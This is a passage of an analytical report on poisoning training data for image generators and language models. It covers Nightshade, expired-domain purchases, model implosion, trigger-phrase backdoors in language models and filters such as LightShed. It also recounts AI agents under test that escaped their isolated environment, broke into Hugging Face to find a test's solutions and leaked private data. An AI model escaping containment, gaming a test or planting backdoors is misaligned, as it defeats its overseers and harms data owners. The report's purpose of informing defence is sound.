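| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

Even the size of the dataset is uncertain. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives LAION-Aesthetics as 120 million pairs, which would lower the estimate for "dragon" to about 2,500. The figures probably differ because LAION released subsets of several sizes.

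Getting 12,500 pictures into the training data would be harder than making them. One picture took 94 seconds to make on a single graphics card, so the whole set would take about two weeks. At MONET's rate of one image kept in 28, the attacker might have to get as many as 350,000 pictures collected for 12,500 to remain.

### What expired domains could supply

Buying expired domains looks less powerful when only images related to the target concept count. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would have bought control of about 40,800 images in LAION-400M. If those images were a random sample, and dragons were as common in LAION-400M as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 42 would have captions related to dragons.

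The attacker can instead choose domains by caption, as Carlini and colleagues did to find 1,000 suitable pictures per word for at most $1,000. That is 24 times as many as 42. But at the same frequency, LAION-400M would contain about 424,000 pictures related to dragons, and 2 per cent of those is about 8,500.

A larger budget might not be enough either. In 2022, 0.71 per cent of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains. If dragon pictures were no more likely than others to be on those domains, an attacker who bought every expired domain would control about 3,000 dragon pictures, well short of 8,500. The attacker would do better with a concept that appears mostly on a few abandoned fan sites. More domains have also expired since 2022.

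An attacker who controls an expired domain also can't choose the captions that make Nightshade most effective. Swapping only the pictures produces dirty-label poison, for which the relevant ratio is closer to 44 per cent than to 2 per cent. Expired domains could therefore provide enough pictures to spoil an unusual word, but probably not a common one in a model trained from scratch on the whole index.

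### How long the damage lasts

An attacker may stop posting poisoned pictures while the developer keeps updating the model. Shan and colleagues tested this case on a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 that they had poisoned with 500 pictures. After training on another 200,000 clean pairs of images and captions, the model still gave the wrong image 84 per cent of the time.

This is less surprising because few of the clean pairs showed the poisoned concept. Among 200,000 random pairs, a concept as common as "dog" appears about 200 times, so the model had still seen more poisoned pictures of the concept than new clean ones. A developer who knew which concept was damaged could probably repair it faster by adding many correct pictures of it, but without knowing that, they have to rely on ordinary updates, which contain few pictures of any one concept.

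### Poisoning many concepts at once

If attackers poison enough concepts, the model also fails on prompts that nobody targeted. Shan and colleagues poisoned a growing number of randomly chosen nouns, adding 100 Nightshade images per noun to the data used to update SDXL. They then measured how well the model's images matched 20,000 ordinary prompts and used FID to measure how far those images were from real ones.

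| Concepts poisoned | Poisoned pictures | Match with prompt (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 25,000 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 50,000 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Random noise, for comparison | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

SDXL with 250 poisoned concepts did worse on both measures than AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017. Even prompts such as "a person" and "seashell" produced visibly damaged pictures. The model trained from scratch needed about 500 poisoned concepts to degrade to a similar level.

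This attack required far more poison than an attack on one concept. The 25,000 poisoned pictures were a fifth of the update if it had 100,000 clean pairs, or a third if it had 50,000. Prompts for unrelated things also failed, which is surprising even with that much poison, since a model could in principle learn 250 false associations and keep the true ones.

Ding and colleagues, who belong to the same Chicago group, call this failure model implosion and offer a theory of it. They treat training as a matching problem. Captions form one network, in which similar captions are close together, and images form another. The model has to learn a mapping from the first to the second, with the training pairs as examples. Their measure of how hard this is, Alignment Difficulty (AD), has two parts:

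AD = (α/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) Σᵢₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its caption, and each D is a distance between 0 and 1. The first part is the average mismatch between an image and its own caption, so a chandelier captioned "a bird" raises it. The second part compares each image-caption pair with every other pair in the dataset, and is large if similar captions have very different images, such as one bird caption paired with an image of a bird and another with an image of a chandelier. The weight α, which the researchers set to 0.8, decides how much each part counts.

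Poisoning one concept hardly changes AD, because the increase can't be much more than α times the poisoned share of the data. With α at 0.8 and 200 of 20,000 pairs poisoned, that limit is about 0.008. The theory predicts that the model will learn the false association as easily as a true one and keep its other associations. In a test with these numbers, a model with "bird" poisoned drew a chandelier for "bird", while a model with "fish" poisoned still drew birds correctly.

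With many poisoned concepts, the false associations conflict with one another and with the true ones. Ding and colleagues prove that AD can rise with the number of poisoned concepts, but only for a simplified case in which different concepts are completely distinct and the attacker arranges the poison suitably. They conjecture that a model fails when AD exceeds what it can learn. It learns an average of the conflicting images, which resembles nothing, instead of choosing between them. The theory doesn't predict the value of AD at which this happens.

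To test the theory, the researchers continued training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-text pairs, with 40 poisoned images for each target concept. They then prompted the model for 1,000 concepts and counted how many of the generated images matched the prompt well enough, as measured by CLIP score.

| Concepts poisoned | Share of data poisoned | AD, dirty-label | Accuracy, dirty-label | AD, clean-label | Accuracy, clean-label |
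|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90% | 0.441 | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 65% | 0.446 | 73% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 43% | 0.453 | 62% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 57% |

Accuracy fell about as much for unpoisoned concepts as for poisoned ones, which confirms that the damage spreads. Within each type of poison, accuracy was also lower when AD was higher, as the theory predicts.

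The evidence that AD explains the collapse is weaker. Each extra concept added 40 poisoned pictures, so the number of concepts and the total amount of poison rose together, and the results in the table can't separate their effects. The second part of AD, which measures conflicts between pairs, fell slightly as the number of poisoned concepts grew. The whole increase in AD came from the first part, which rises whenever more pictures are mismatched with their captions. The researchers suggest that randomly chosen poison distorts the network in different directions, and that these distortions partly cancel out.

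AD also fails to rank the two kinds of poison correctly. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts gives a lower AD than dirty-label poison in 100 (0.465 against 0.470) but does more damage. This may be because the researchers calculated AD with CLIP, which still recognises an altered picture of a bird as a bird, while the generator's encoder encodes it as something else.

A test on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, offers some evidence that the variety of concepts matters as well as the amount of poison. With eight classes poisoned, almost a third of the training data was poison, but the model still drew the other two classes correctly 87 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model did not implode because ten classes are easy to learn even with false labels. The results are too erratic to settle the question, though, since accuracy on the clean classes was only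 62 per cent when two classes were poisoned, against 96 per cent with none.

A collapsed model is hard to repair. When the researchers trained the model with clean-label poison in 500 concepts on clean data only, its accuracy rose from 57 to 70 per cent after 10,000 pairs, but only to 73 per cent after 30,000. The researchers recommend returning to a copy saved before the attack, which is possible only if the developer kept one and knows when the poisoning began.

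An outsider would struggle to collapse a large commercial model this way. The smallest poisoned share in the table is 8 per cent, which would be 12 million images in Mage-Flow's fine-tuning set of 150 million pairs. This assumes that the effect depends on the share of poisoned images rather than their number, which nobody has established at this size. A company that updates a model on 50,000 scraped images is much more vulnerable, since an attacker would need only 4,000 poisoned images to reach 8 per cent.

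### Why 250 documents were enough for text models

The best evidence on how poisoning changes with scale comes from language models, and at first it seems to contradict the 2 per cent ratio. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison every model they tried, whatever the size of the dataset. The work came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

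The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models got more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter in the standard runs. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

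An attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised perplexity, a score for how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, although the 250 documents' share of the training tokens was more than twenty times smaller (0.00016 per cent, compared with 0.0035 per cent).

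The difference from Nightshade is probably in the target. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so extra clean documents don't teach the model a different response to it. A larger image dataset, by contrast, contains more clean dogs. A simple formula covers both cases:

poison needed ≈ a + b × r × N

Here a is the minimum number of poisoned examples needed for the behaviour, b is the extra poison needed for each competing clean example, and r × N is the number of competing clean examples, as before. For a phrase that never appears in clean data, r is zero and only the constant a remains. For a common concept, the second term grows with the size of the dataset.

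This formula is an inference from two separate lines of work, since the text experiments used rare triggers and Nightshade targets common words. But it fits well with another experiment by Souly and colleagues, who also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack, but the extra examples were harmless requests, which don't compete with the poison. The researchers always kept the number of refused harmful requests, which do compete, equal to the number of poisoned examples.

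They also suggest that the minimum may exist because a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps before it learns the behaviour. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack needed more of them in total.

The 250 documents may not be enough to attack a finished chatbot. The behaviour was simple, and in the researchers' own smaller tests it did not survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also weakened with continued training on clean text, but only slowly.

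If the same rule holds for image generators, a few hundred pictures with a rare trigger could plant a backdoor in a model of any size. Silent Branding hints at this, since 150 pictures with a trigger phrase worked about as well as 3,000 without one, but Jang and colleagues tested this on only one size of dataset. Developers who use a captioning model to replace web captions also have a protection that the text models in these experiments lacked, because the captioning model would normally leave out a meaningless phrase. The attacker would then need a visible trigger that the captioning model reliably names and that rarely appears in clean images.

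## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In the experiments on image and text models, researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves. Outside the laboratory, many people have had the means to poison training data, and a few have tried. Artists have downloaded tools for poisoning their own pictures, and a Polish disinformation specialist has accused Russia of filling a public image library with propaganda that AI models learn from. Companies have also left models and datasets open to strangers.

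None of these reports identifies an image generator damaged by poisoned data. The closest case is at ByteDance, where an intern sabotaged a training task, reportedly by using malicious code rather than by changing the training data.

### Glaze and Nightshade

The University of Chicago group that developed Nightshade also makes Glaze, a tool meant to protect an artist's style. Someone can imitate a living illustrator by fine-tuning a downloaded generator on 10 or 20 of the illustrator's pictures. To make this harder, Glaze first makes a copy of each picture in a very different style, such as an oil painting if the artist works in charcoal. It then changes the original's pixels slightly, so that an image encoder represents the original much as it would the oil painting. The picture still looks like a charcoal drawing to people, but a model fine-tuned on such pictures should produce images that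 look like oil paintings.

Nightshade does a similar calculation, but it disguises the subject of the picture instead of its style, and it is meant to damage the model for everyone who uses it.

Glaze can help an artist who uses it alone, as long as the imitator can't find enough unaltered pictures. Nightshade depends on many people poisoning the same concept, because one altered picture of a dragon has no noticeable effect on a generator trained on hundreds of thousands of them.

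The group released Nightshade on 18 January 2024. The group's leader, Ben Zhao, told VentureBeat that people had downloaded the tool 250,000 times in five days. The team didn't track where the downloads came from, according to Artnet News (2024), and the figure doesn't measure how many people went on to poison a picture and post it.

Even on generous assumptions, 250,000 pictures would have little effect on a very large model. If every download led to one poisoned picture, a developer collected them all, and 0.1 per cent showed dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, there would be 250 poisoned pictures of dogs. At the 2 per cent ratio that Shan and colleagues measured, poisoning a model trained from scratch on that dataset would take at least 12,000.

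A style that is popular with artists would be easier to poison. By the same ratio, poisoning "anime" would take about 4,300 pictures, or 1.7 per cent of the 250,000. But if the developer's filters kept only one picture in 28, as MONET's did, almost half of the 250,000 would have to be anime. The ratio also applies only if all the poisoned pictures pull the word towards the same wrong subject, and artists working separately may not all choose the same one.

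A company that fine-tunes a model on a small set of illustrations from an art-sharing site is more exposed to poisoning than one that trains on a much larger dataset, because far fewer Nightshade-treated images would make up a noticeable share of its data.

### The dispute over protective poisoning

Artists object that developers profit from their work without paying them. According to the University of Chicago page on the two tools, image generators would not work without art by hundreds of thousands of people and are putting many of those people out of business.

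An artist can add a do-not-crawl instruction to their website or join an opt-out list, but each AI developer decides whether to comply. The artist usually can't check, because few outsiders can see the training data. Nightshade's creators therefore describe it as a deterrent. A developer who ignores opt-outs must either accept some risk of damage to its model or pay to find the poisoned pictures, and at some point buying licences may be cheaper.

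Critics reply that developers already filter their data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes this argument, and LightShed's high detection rate supports it. But filtering doesn't necessarily defeat the artists. If a developer detects a Nightshade picture and discards it, the picture isn't used for training, which is what the artist asked for. The artist loses only if the developer can clean the picture with little effort and train on it.

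The objection about harm to other people is harder to answer. TechRadar points out that specialised systems often use narrower datasets with fewer security checks. Its examples are a medical assistant that gives bad advice about one condition and banking software with a hidden flaw. Altered drawings are unlikely to cause either, but the same reasoning applies to image generators. A student or small company that trains on a public dataset probably filters less than a large developer, and may not know that its maintainers ignored opt-outs. The people who later use the model also had no part in that decision.

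A deterrent aimed at large developers may therefore mostly harm small ones. Artists could answer that small developers also use their work without permission, and could have avoided the harm by leaving it out. That answer is stronger against a developer who scraped an artist's website than against one who downloaded a dataset in good faith.

The legality of using Nightshade is also uncertain. Artists can normally alter and publish their own pictures, and the developer chose to copy them. But many countries prohibit deliberate damage to other people's computer systems, and Nightshade is meant to make a model work worse. A court might have to decide whether posting an altered picture on one's own website counts as such damage.

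Given the number of downloads, artists have almost certainly posted pictures altered with Nightshade, and crawlers have probably collected some of them. That would change some training data, but it doesn't establish that any model has been affected. TechRadar gives no example of a commercial model that protective poisoning has harmed.

### Russian material on Wikimedia Commons

Wikimedia Commons is a library of more than 140 million freely licensed pictures, recordings and other files. Anyone can edit it. In June 2026 the Polish Press Agency (PAP) reported Marcin Żabiński's claim that Russia uses the library for propaganda. Żabiński heads Kybernetes, a Polish institute that studies technology and politics, and sits on a council that advises Poland's foreign minister on disinformation.

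Forsal.pl's *Czy sztuczna inteligencja powiela dezinformację?* reports that a search of Wikimedia Commons in English for "annexation of Crimea" returned 51 results, more than 40 of them from the Russian president's website or a Russian television station in Sevastopol. Some show rallies in favour of joining Russia. Another shows Denys Berezovsky, a Ukrainian naval commander accused of treason, swearing loyalty to Crimea's pro-Russian authorities. Żabiński believes there is so much of this material on Commons because the site is an important source of training data.

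AI developers use images from Wikimedia Commons. GPIC, for example, takes some of its pictures from Wikimedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Commons, says the bandwidth used to download its media files has grown by 50 per cent since 2024, and attributes the growth to programs that collect openly licensed images for AI models.

Wikimedia Polska, the Polish Wikimedia association, looked at PAP's examples and consulted active volunteers. It replied that it saw no grounds for claiming documented, coordinated Russian interference. Dagens adds that the association attributed much of the material to open licences. This is plausible, because Commons accepts only files that anyone may reuse. A government that gives its pictures away will have more of them there than a news agency that sells them, so the number of Russian files is poor evidence of coordination.

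The reply doesn't rule out a plan either. Volunteers can spot a false caption or a crude forgery but would struggle to recognise coordination among accounts that each upload genuine, correctly licensed files.

A model would learn the same thing whether or not anyone coordinated the uploads. However, the 51 results seem to be mainly videos, and text-to-image models train on still pictures. The still pictures that Forsal.pl describes include photographs of the signing of the treaty by which Russia claimed Crimea. These photographs are real, so a filter that compares pictures with captions would probably not remove them, and recaptioning would not change much.

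Any effect these pictures have comes from what they leave out. A model trained mostly on pictures of ceremonies and cheering crowds might produce those when asked for the annexation of Crimea, and omit the soldiers. In a dataset drawn from the whole web, news agency photographs would probably outnumber the Russian ones. In a dataset limited to open licences, the balance could be closer to that of the search results, where about four in five pictures came from Russian sources. Using a few open libraries avoids copyright problems but brings this risk of imbalance.

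Żabiński also warned that a misleading file description could change how a model interprets a picture. This is a real risk for developers who train on original captions and a smaller one for those who replace them. He added that pictures may contain hidden instructions for AI models, though he didn't report finding any on Commons. A text-to-image model doesn't follow instructions in its training pictures, but a captioning model might, and could then write a false caption, as in adversarial mislabelling.

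The files exist, and anyone can repeat the search. But Żabiński's argument is based on what is in the library, not on a test of a model trained on it.

### Four failures of access

Other reports concern people or programs that gained access to models, datasets or training tasks.

| Incident | What could have changed | What is known to have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage link, 2020–2023 | Every file in a storage account, including image-recognition models | No change reported |
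| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Several organisations' models, and 14 popular datasets | A researcher added a test repository |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | A research project's training tasks | The intern disrupted training |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | Not fully disclosed | AI agents copied private data into a public dataset |

In July 2020, Microsoft researchers published code for image recognition on GitHub, with a link for downloading the trained models. In June 2023, the security company Wiz found that the link opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that anyone with the link could also delete or overwrite files. An attacker could have replaced one of the models, and people who followed Microsoft's instructions would have downloaded the replacement.

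Microsoft could have noticed the problem when the link expired in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051 the next day. Microsoft's own scanner also flagged the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm (Microsoft, 2023).

Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft says that no customer data was exposed and that customers faced no risk, but it doesn't say whether anyone had overwritten a file. Wiz doesn't report any changed files either. The records may not show whether this happened, because the storage service keeps detailed logs only if the owner switches them on. By default, according to Wiz, it keeps summary figures for up to 93 days, and the link was public for almost three years. Microsoft could have compared the published models with its original copies, but it doesn't mention doing so.

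The models in this account recognised images rather than generating them, but a similar mistake could affect a generator because developers reuse image encoders, filters and captioning models trained by other organisations.

Five months later, the security company Lasso found a more widespread problem on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets. Programs log in to the site with tokens, which work like passwords, and people sometimes publish their code without removing the token. Lasso searched public code and found 1,681 working tokens (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). Of these, 655 let the holder make changes as well as read, and 77 of those gave access to organisations' accounts. To show the access was real, the researchers created a model repository called "test" in the account Meta uses for its Llama models.

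The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets, each downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, someone with a token could have changed any picture or caption in the dataset, and people would have downloaded the altered files from the official page.

Lanyado doesn't name the 14 datasets, so they may have contained only text. The download figures can't be compared directly with the 800 or so dataset downloads that Carlini and colleagues detected, because a single training program may fetch the same files many times. The researchers say they changed none of the datasets, and several companies cancelled their tokens on the day Lasso told them. Lanyado doesn't say whether anyone else had found and used the tokens first.

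### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the only company in these cases to have confirmed that an insider deliberately interfered with training. It dismissed an intern in August 2024 and made the case public on 19 October, after rumours spread on Chinese social media.

*The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) puts the damage at $10 million in its headline, but the article says only that the intern may have caused real damage. According to *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* (Chen), ByteDance called the online reports exaggerated and inaccurate. The company has an obvious interest in playing down the damage, but the rumours are not good evidence that it was large.

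The intern had interfered with a research project in ByteDance's commercial technology team. In the statement quoted by Futurism, ByteDance says only that the incident did not affect its formal commercial projects, online business or large models. It doesn't say that the research project was unharmed, or what kind of model the team was training. Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, goes further than this statement and writes that the incident had no impact on the project.

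Lv describes the sabotage as malicious code, so there is no evidence that the intern poisoned any data, and filters on images and captions would not have stopped it. But the case shows that attackers with inside access exist, though research on web data tends to ignore them.

### The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by finding its solutions. They did not appear to be trying to poison anything.

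Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the intruding agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to the later timeline, they accessed five customer datasets, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. Access means that the agents could read the data, not that they changed it.

In its July disclosure, Hugging Face reported that it had verified its published software packages were clean, but for public models and datasets it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The second claim is weaker because the company might not have noticed a change. However, it had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, which it used to reconstruct what they had done, so its statement is stronger evidence than Microsoft's silence about overwritten files.

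OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published about six weeks after the first disclosure, says that some of the agents copied private evaluation data into a public Hugging Face dataset. It describes a leak, but doesn't say that the agents altered existing training examples or that the data was connected to an image generator.

The agents left a lot of evidence, partly because so many were active at once. A person who wanted to poison a dataset would need to change only some files and would have good reason to do it quietly.

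### Why the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence

It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that nobody has poisoned an image generator. How much the lack of a confirmed case proves depends on how likely a successful attack would be to become public. If q is that probability, then hearing of no case changes the odds that an attack has succeeded as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − q)

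Suppose someone starts with even odds that a particular generator has been poisoned. If nine in ten successful attacks became public, the absence of any report would lower the probability from 50 to about 9 per cent. If only one in ten did, it would lower it to about 47 per cent. Nobody knows the actual share, but there are several reasons to think it is low.

Outsiders can rarely examine the training data, and the summaries that developers publish are too general to reveal poisoning. Even a public dataset is hard to search thoroughly, as Carlini and colleagues found when they looked for past split-view attacks.

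Poisoning can also look like an ordinary fault. Image generators sometimes draw dogs with too many legs even without being poisoned, and a user who gets one will probably try again. If a developer traces a fault to poisoned pictures, announcing it could embarrass the company and encourage imitators. Microsoft and users of Hugging Face learned from outside security companies that their links and tokens were exposed, and ByteDance spoke publicly only after the rumours had spread.

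The lack of public reports is better evidence against frequent poisoning than against a single case. If each successful attack independently had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that 30 attacks all stayed secret would be about 4 per cent. But this applies mainly to attacks that users can see, such as one that makes a generator draw cats when asked for dogs. A backdoor that works only with a secret trigger is much less likely to become public, so 30 of those could easily go unreported.

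## Tests of filtering and cleaning poisoned images

A successful attack may never become public, so developers need to check their data even if they haven't heard of one. They can look for poisoned images before training and discard them, or try to remove the poison and keep the images.

Published tests of these defences have produced very different results. In one study, general filters, which look for anything unusual, missed about half of the Nightshade pictures, and the attack still worked. A detector trained on Nightshade pictures found almost all of them. Developers can easily get pictures to train such a detector when the poison comes from a tool anyone can download, but not when an attacker keeps the method private.

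### How to read a filter's scores

Researchers usually describe a filter with three numbers:

precision = poisoned images flagged / all images flagged

recall = poisoned images flagged / all poisoned images

false positive rate = good images flagged / all good images

Suppose a dataset has 100 million good images and 10,000 poisoned ones. A filter with a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a recall of 47 per cent would discard 10 million good images and 4,700 poisoned ones, and miss the other 5,300 poisoned ones. About one in 2,100 discarded images would be poisoned, a precision of about 0.05 per cent.

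Precision depends heavily on the proportion of images that are poisoned. If the same filter ran on 10,000 good and 10,000 poisoned images, it would flag 1,000 of the good ones and 4,700 of the poisoned ones, giving a precision of 82 per cent. High precision in a laboratory test is therefore weak evidence of how precise a filter would be on a web dataset in which poison is rare.

### General filters against Nightshade

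Shan and colleagues tested five defences against their own attack, using 300 poisoned samples for each concept. They set the filters to a false positive rate of 10 per cent.

| Defence | Precision | Recall | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard pairs with high training loss | 73% | 47% | under 5 points |
| Discard pairs whose caption and image match poorly | 63% | 47% | under 4 points |
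| The same, against dirty-label poison | 91% | 89% | not reported |
| Discard pairs with unusual gradients | not reported | under 32% | not reported |
| Replace every caption | – | – | under 6 points |

The fifth defence, which counts how often each concept appears, produced no comparable scores.

The high-loss filter runs each pair through a clean pretrained model and discards the pairs that the model predicts worst. Nightshade pairs should stand out, because the generator's encoder represents the picture as a cat while the caption describes a dog. But many ordinary web pairs also have a high loss, because their captions are vague or their pictures are strange. Shan and colleagues object that discarding these ordinary pairs would hurt the model on unusual prompts. The number of lost images is probably less of a problem, because developers already discard far more than 10 per cent of what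 they collect.

The matching filter uses an alignment model such as CLIP to score how well each caption fits its image. It found most of the dirty-label poison but less than half of the Nightshade pictures. Shan and colleagues suggest that it missed the rest because an alignment model responds mostly to the subject of a picture, so it still recognises a dog after Nightshade has altered the fine detail. A generator's encoder is affected because it has to preserve enough of that detail to reconstruct the picture. They add that an alignment model customised to respond to the poison might work better, but they didn't build one.

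A gradient is the set of changes that a training example would make to the model's weights. The gradient filter looked for examples whose gradients pointed in an unusual direction. Even when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned, it found less than a third of the poisoned examples.

A sudden rise in captions about one concept, such as dogs, could reveal an attack. To see how much concept counts vary without an attack, the researchers drew pairs of random samples from LAION-5B, with 500,000 image-text pairs in each sample. On average, more than 19 per cent of concepts differed in frequency by over 30 per cent between the two samples. Adding 300 poisoned pairs to the million used to train a model from scratch usually changed the target concept's frequency by less than 30 per cent, because the average target concept already had 2,260 related clean images.

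The count should be more useful for a small update. If 100,000 new pairs include about 100 pictures of dogs, adding 300 poisoned ones would quadruple that number. But news and fashions can cause similar jumps, and a person who checked the extra pictures would see ordinary dogs.

The precision figures in the table would not hold in real training data. With a false positive rate of 10 per cent and a recall of 47 per cent, a precision of 73 per cent is possible only if the test had fewer than two clean images for every poisoned one. In an update with 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poisoned ones, the same filter would flag about 10,000 clean pairs and 141 poisoned ones, so its precision would be 1.4 per cent.

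### Why removing half the poison is not enough

Filtering with a recall of 47 per cent removes 141 of 300 poisoned samples. The remaining 159 are more than enough for an attack, since 100 samples made SDXL fail 85 per cent of the time. An attacker who began with 100 samples would still have 53 left, and 50 were enough for success rates of 70 to 80 per cent.

If the high-loss and matching filters made independent mistakes, using both would remove 72 per cent of the poisoned samples but still leave 84 of the 300. It would also discard 19 per cent of the good images.

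An attacker who expects a filter can also post more pictures. To have s poisoned pictures remain after filtering, the attacker needs

pictures posted = s / (1 − recall)

To get 100 poisoned images past a filter, an attacker has to post 189 if the filter catches 47 per cent of them and 909 if it catches 89 per cent. Doubling the number of images is easy when an attack needs only a few hundred, but harder when it already needs more than 12,000, as Nightshade might for "dragon" in a model trained from scratch on 600 million image-text pairs. A mediocre filter is therefore more useful for a large training run than for a small update.

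### Replacing the captions

Recaptioning works against ordinary dirty-label poison. To test it against Nightshade, Shan and colleagues replaced every caption in the training data with one written by BLIP, a public captioning model. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6 points for both the model trained from scratch and SDXL.

BLIP usually recognised the dog in a poisoned picture and accurately captioned it as a dog. The generator's encoder still represents the picture as a cat, so the pair remains poisoned. The new caption would match what the generator learns from only if the captioning model were fooled in the same way as the encoder. A captioning model that was better at recognising dogs would only describe the dog more reliably, although Shan and colleagues say that the defence depends on building a more robust captioning model.

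Recaptioning also lets attackers target the model that writes the captions, as in adversarial mislabelling. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) made BLIP write chosen captions by changing seven of the 577 small squares into which BLIP divides a picture. Parekh computed the change from 20 photographs, and it worked on 94 to 96 per cent of new ones. An attacker could therefore compute it once and paste it onto any picture. But Parekh had full access to BLIP and did not limit how strongly the attack altered each square, so a reviewer might notice the noisy patches. The test sets had only 50 pictures each.

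### A detector trained on the poison

Shan and colleagues assumed that a developer would have the program that makes the poison, but none of the defences they tested learned from the program's output. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues at Cambridge, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Texas at San Antonio presented LightShed, a defence that does learn from that output.

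Anyone can download Nightshade, so a developer can run it on clean pictures and compare each one before and after to find the perturbation. With enough examples, the developer can train a model to recognise such perturbations in new pictures.

LightShed uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, training makes the first half suppress the picture's subject and the second half reconstruct the perturbation. For a picture x, the output is an estimated perturbation δ̂, and LightShed then applies two rules:

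flag x as poisoned if H(δ̂) > threshold

cleaned picture = x − δ̂

H is Shannon entropy, which is higher when the values in δ̂ are more varied. The estimate δ̂ should be almost blank, with low entropy, for a clean picture and should show a visible pattern for a poisoned one. Subtracting that pattern from the poisoned picture should restore something close to the original.

*LightShed* reports a recall of 99.98 per cent on Nightshade pictures and no false positives. At that recall, an attacker would have to post 500,000 pictures for 100 to go undetected. Making all 500,000 would take about a year and a half on one graphics card, at the 94 seconds per picture that Shan and colleagues measured.

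The absence of false positives is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If a test on 10,000 clean images produced no false positives, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a filter would discard 30,000 of 100 million clean images, compared with 10 million at a rate of 10 per cent.

LightShed's performance on other tools is less clear. Foerster and colleagues also tested it on Glaze, and say that a single model can recognise poison from several tools. But LightShed's project page says it detects "known poisoning techniques", so these results are evidence about existing tools rather than unknown ones. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations* attributes LightShed's success to the regular patterns that current tools produce, and suggests making perturbations less regular in response.

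Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) present the clearest challenge to LightShed in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*. They tested it on Mist, a tool that, like Glaze, is meant to stop people from imitating an artist's work. They protected photographs of cats with Mist, cleaned them with a version of LightShed that its developers had trained for Mist, and trained a generator on the cleaned photographs to produce images of cats. Fifteen people compared these images with those from a generator trained on unprotected photographs, and preferred the latter in more than 85 per cent of comparisons. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed doesn't remove Mist effectively.

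That conclusion may be too strong. The same people showed no significant preference for images from unprotected photographs over images from protected, uncleaned photographs. Mist may therefore have had little visible effect in this test, and LightShed may have damaged the photographs while cleaning them. The study also didn't test detection, which is all that matters to a developer who plans to discard the flagged pictures.

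### Cleaning with ordinary image-to-image models

Pleimling and colleagues' main result is that general-purpose image-to-image models, which produce a new version of a picture from a written instruction, can remove many protections. The researchers gave several of these models protected pictures with simple instructions such as "Denoise the image". The open models convert the picture to a latent, add random noise and remove it. Small perturbations tend to disappear with the noise, because the model rebuilds the picture from what it has learned about ordinary images.

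The tests covered six protections, four of which are hidden marks that let someone trace a picture or its use in training. The table shows the results for one cleaning model per protection.

| Protection | What the researchers measured | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable (prevents face manipulation) | Faces an attacker could reproduce | 0% | 78% |
| Mist (prevents imitation) | Van Gogh among CLIP's top three guesses for the style | 1.3% | 75% |
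| SIREN (hidden mark) | Marks detected | 100% | 2% |
| PRC (hidden mark) | Marks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring (hidden mark) | Marks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE (hidden mark) | Marks detected | 100% | 88% |

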